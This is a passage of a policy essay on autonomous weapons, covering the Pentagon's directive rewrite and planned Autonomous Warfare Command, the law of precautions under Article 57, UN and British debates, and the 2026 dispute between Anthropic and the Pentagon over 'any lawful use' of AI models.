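### The 2026 rewrite and a command for autonomous warfare

President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. That deadline passed in early September 2026, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version since.

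Senator Ruben Gallego's objections concern American interests as much as civilians. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American bases, and that the host might then close the bases. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, and whether the group developing these weapons had its own staff to address civilian harm.

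Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a narrower change. There is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan would update the definitions and keep the rest. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because by the time a weapon is in service its designers have largely settled what a supervisor can see and stop. This reasoning fits the Patriot case well, since training could not have made up for a mode that gave the crew so few points at which to intervene.

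Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to spread drones and robots through all the services. Vincent reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange". The mission as Vincent quotes it doesn't mention human judgment.

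The president can create the command alone, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and the buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate's draft defence bill proposes a rival version with its own authority over operational tests. That would be convenient, but the organisation in charge of fielding drones would also judge whether they work.

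Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth said realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will be used to test the new systems. Combat supplies things a test range lacks, including a real enemy, but testing there also means measuring the error rate on real drivers. The planned career paths for robotics specialists could do more for approval in advance, if they produce officers who know how a given drone fails and who stay in the job long enough to become good at it, which Patriot crews mostly did not.

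### What the law of precautions asks

The main legal text is Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

Article 57 places duties on people who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they may not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must give civilians effective warning if circumstances permit. Someone must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

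What the duty to verify requires on the coast road depends on what counts as one attack. If each strike on a vehicle is an attack, somebody should arguably verify each vehicle. If the whole four-hour operation is the attack, the officer can try to verify in advance by studying the traffic and the tests. Lawyers disagree about which definition is right.

What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances. If the drones carry cameras and the link works, a person can feasibly look before each strike, and a commander who assigns nobody to do so needs a strong justification. If the enemy is jamming the link, this may not be feasible. The commander should then ask whether another method is feasible, such as a shorter window or a crewed aircraft.

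The duty to cancel is harder to satisfy, because someone has to notice that circumstances have changed and be able to call off the attack. If refugees start down the road at 04:00, drones without a communications link will continue under an order that was sound at 02:00. An approver can reduce the risk by keeping the window short enough that little is likely to change, or by having the drones return when traffic rises above an agreed level.

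The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Developers have to turn that rule into a numerical threshold. They can let the drones attack only when the software rates a vehicle as at least 99 percent likely to be military, or they can set the threshold at 90 percent. The higher threshold spares more civilians but lets more ammunition through. Whoever chooses it makes part of the legal judgment, and that person may well be an engineer who has never heard of the coast road.

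### The UN talks and the British debate

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven principles, including that the law of war applies in full and that people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. Since 2023 an expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. The group's work was intended for a review conference in November 2026.

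The members decide by consensus, so one military power can block a text that everybody else accepts. Supporters of a treaty have therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 for a non-binding resolution calling for further talks and only three, including Russia, voted against. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but in September of that year Zampaglione and colleagues still described the legal and ethical framework as contested and incomplete.

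Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this is open to interpretation. In June 2026, Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

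The point about jamming and speed is fair, because a British drone that waits for permission through a blocked link is useless while its opponent keeps flying. But an enemy's indifference to civilians doesn't change Britain's legal duties or how often a British drone mistakes a van for an army truck. Officials would need test results to argue that the change is safe as well as useful. Other NATO countries are debating similar steps. The United States is pressing for autonomous weapons, but even there a senior special operations officer urged care that AI deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

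### Prohibition, authorisation, advance judgment or necessity

Supporters of a ban argue that no machine should decide to kill a person. If the drones kill two drivers on the coast road, no person decided that those drivers should die. Zampaglione and colleagues also discuss at length the worry that nobody would be held responsible for such an attack. A ban would be difficult to verify, because a software update can turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one. It might also take away defences against missiles. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has tried to address this last objection by proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to regulate the rest.

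Others would allow the software to find targets but have a person authorise each attack. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for this from his experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He still thinks a person must make the decision in close ground combat, because software compares patterns and can't tell whether a crouching child is hiding, playing or planting a bomb.

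Ramos's story doesn't fit that claim well, because a skilled person with several sources still made the wrong call. He concedes that AI might have flagged a contradiction. The story better supports his other point, about responsibility, because he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in well-controlled airspace, but the Patriot case is a warning that airspace can be less orderly than it looks.

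Supporters of advance judgment, the position behind the American directive, answer that a person can exercise real control by setting tight limits on area, time and targets. The Cipher Brief article proposes that commanders state, for every type of mission, where people sit in the decision and how much delay and risk that adds, and that they keep human authorisation for slow, high-stakes decisions. This is reasonable if the approver has the error rate and the traffic count, but without them, setting a boundary on a map is closer to guessing than to judgment.

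The argument from military necessity, that an army that waits for human approval will lose, is strongest for defense against a mass of incoming missiles. Even Hawley, despite what he saw with Patriot, thinks a high level of automation is clearly needed there, because operators who intervened in each interception would be overwhelmed. The argument is much weaker when the targets are trucks on a public road. Military necessity also doesn't legally excuse an attack that the rules forbid.

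These camps are closer on some weapons than their slogans suggest. Few of them would make a sailor approve each shot at a missile ten seconds away, or send an untested swarm into a city. They mainly disagree about cases like the coast road, where the targets are military, civilians are close by and the link may fail.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the same disagreement became a contract dispute. A Pentagon order of 9 January required suppliers to allow the department "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company.

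Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and that supplying them for this use would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. But he said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans, but it objected to a private company setting the terms. In its view, elected leaders and the armed forces are responsible for deciding what is lawful, and a supplier that can veto a use might disrupt an operation at a critical moment.

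Both sides make a reasonable argument, partly because they were arguing about different things. Anthropic's claim is about the error rate, which nobody has published tests to settle, while the Pentagon's is about who decides. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute for public rules, since voters can't change them and the next supplier may not have them. But "any lawful use" excludes less than it seems to, because no American law bans autonomous weapons outright and the government can rewrite the directive that restrains them, as it set out to do in June. If the Pentagon really had no plans for such weapons, the clause would have caused it little trouble at the time. It might have caused more later, particularly if the two sides had then disagreed over whether an interceptor such as Octopus was "fully autonomous".

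By 1 October an American appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The ruling doesn't establish whether any supplier's model can tell an army truck from a water tanker at night.
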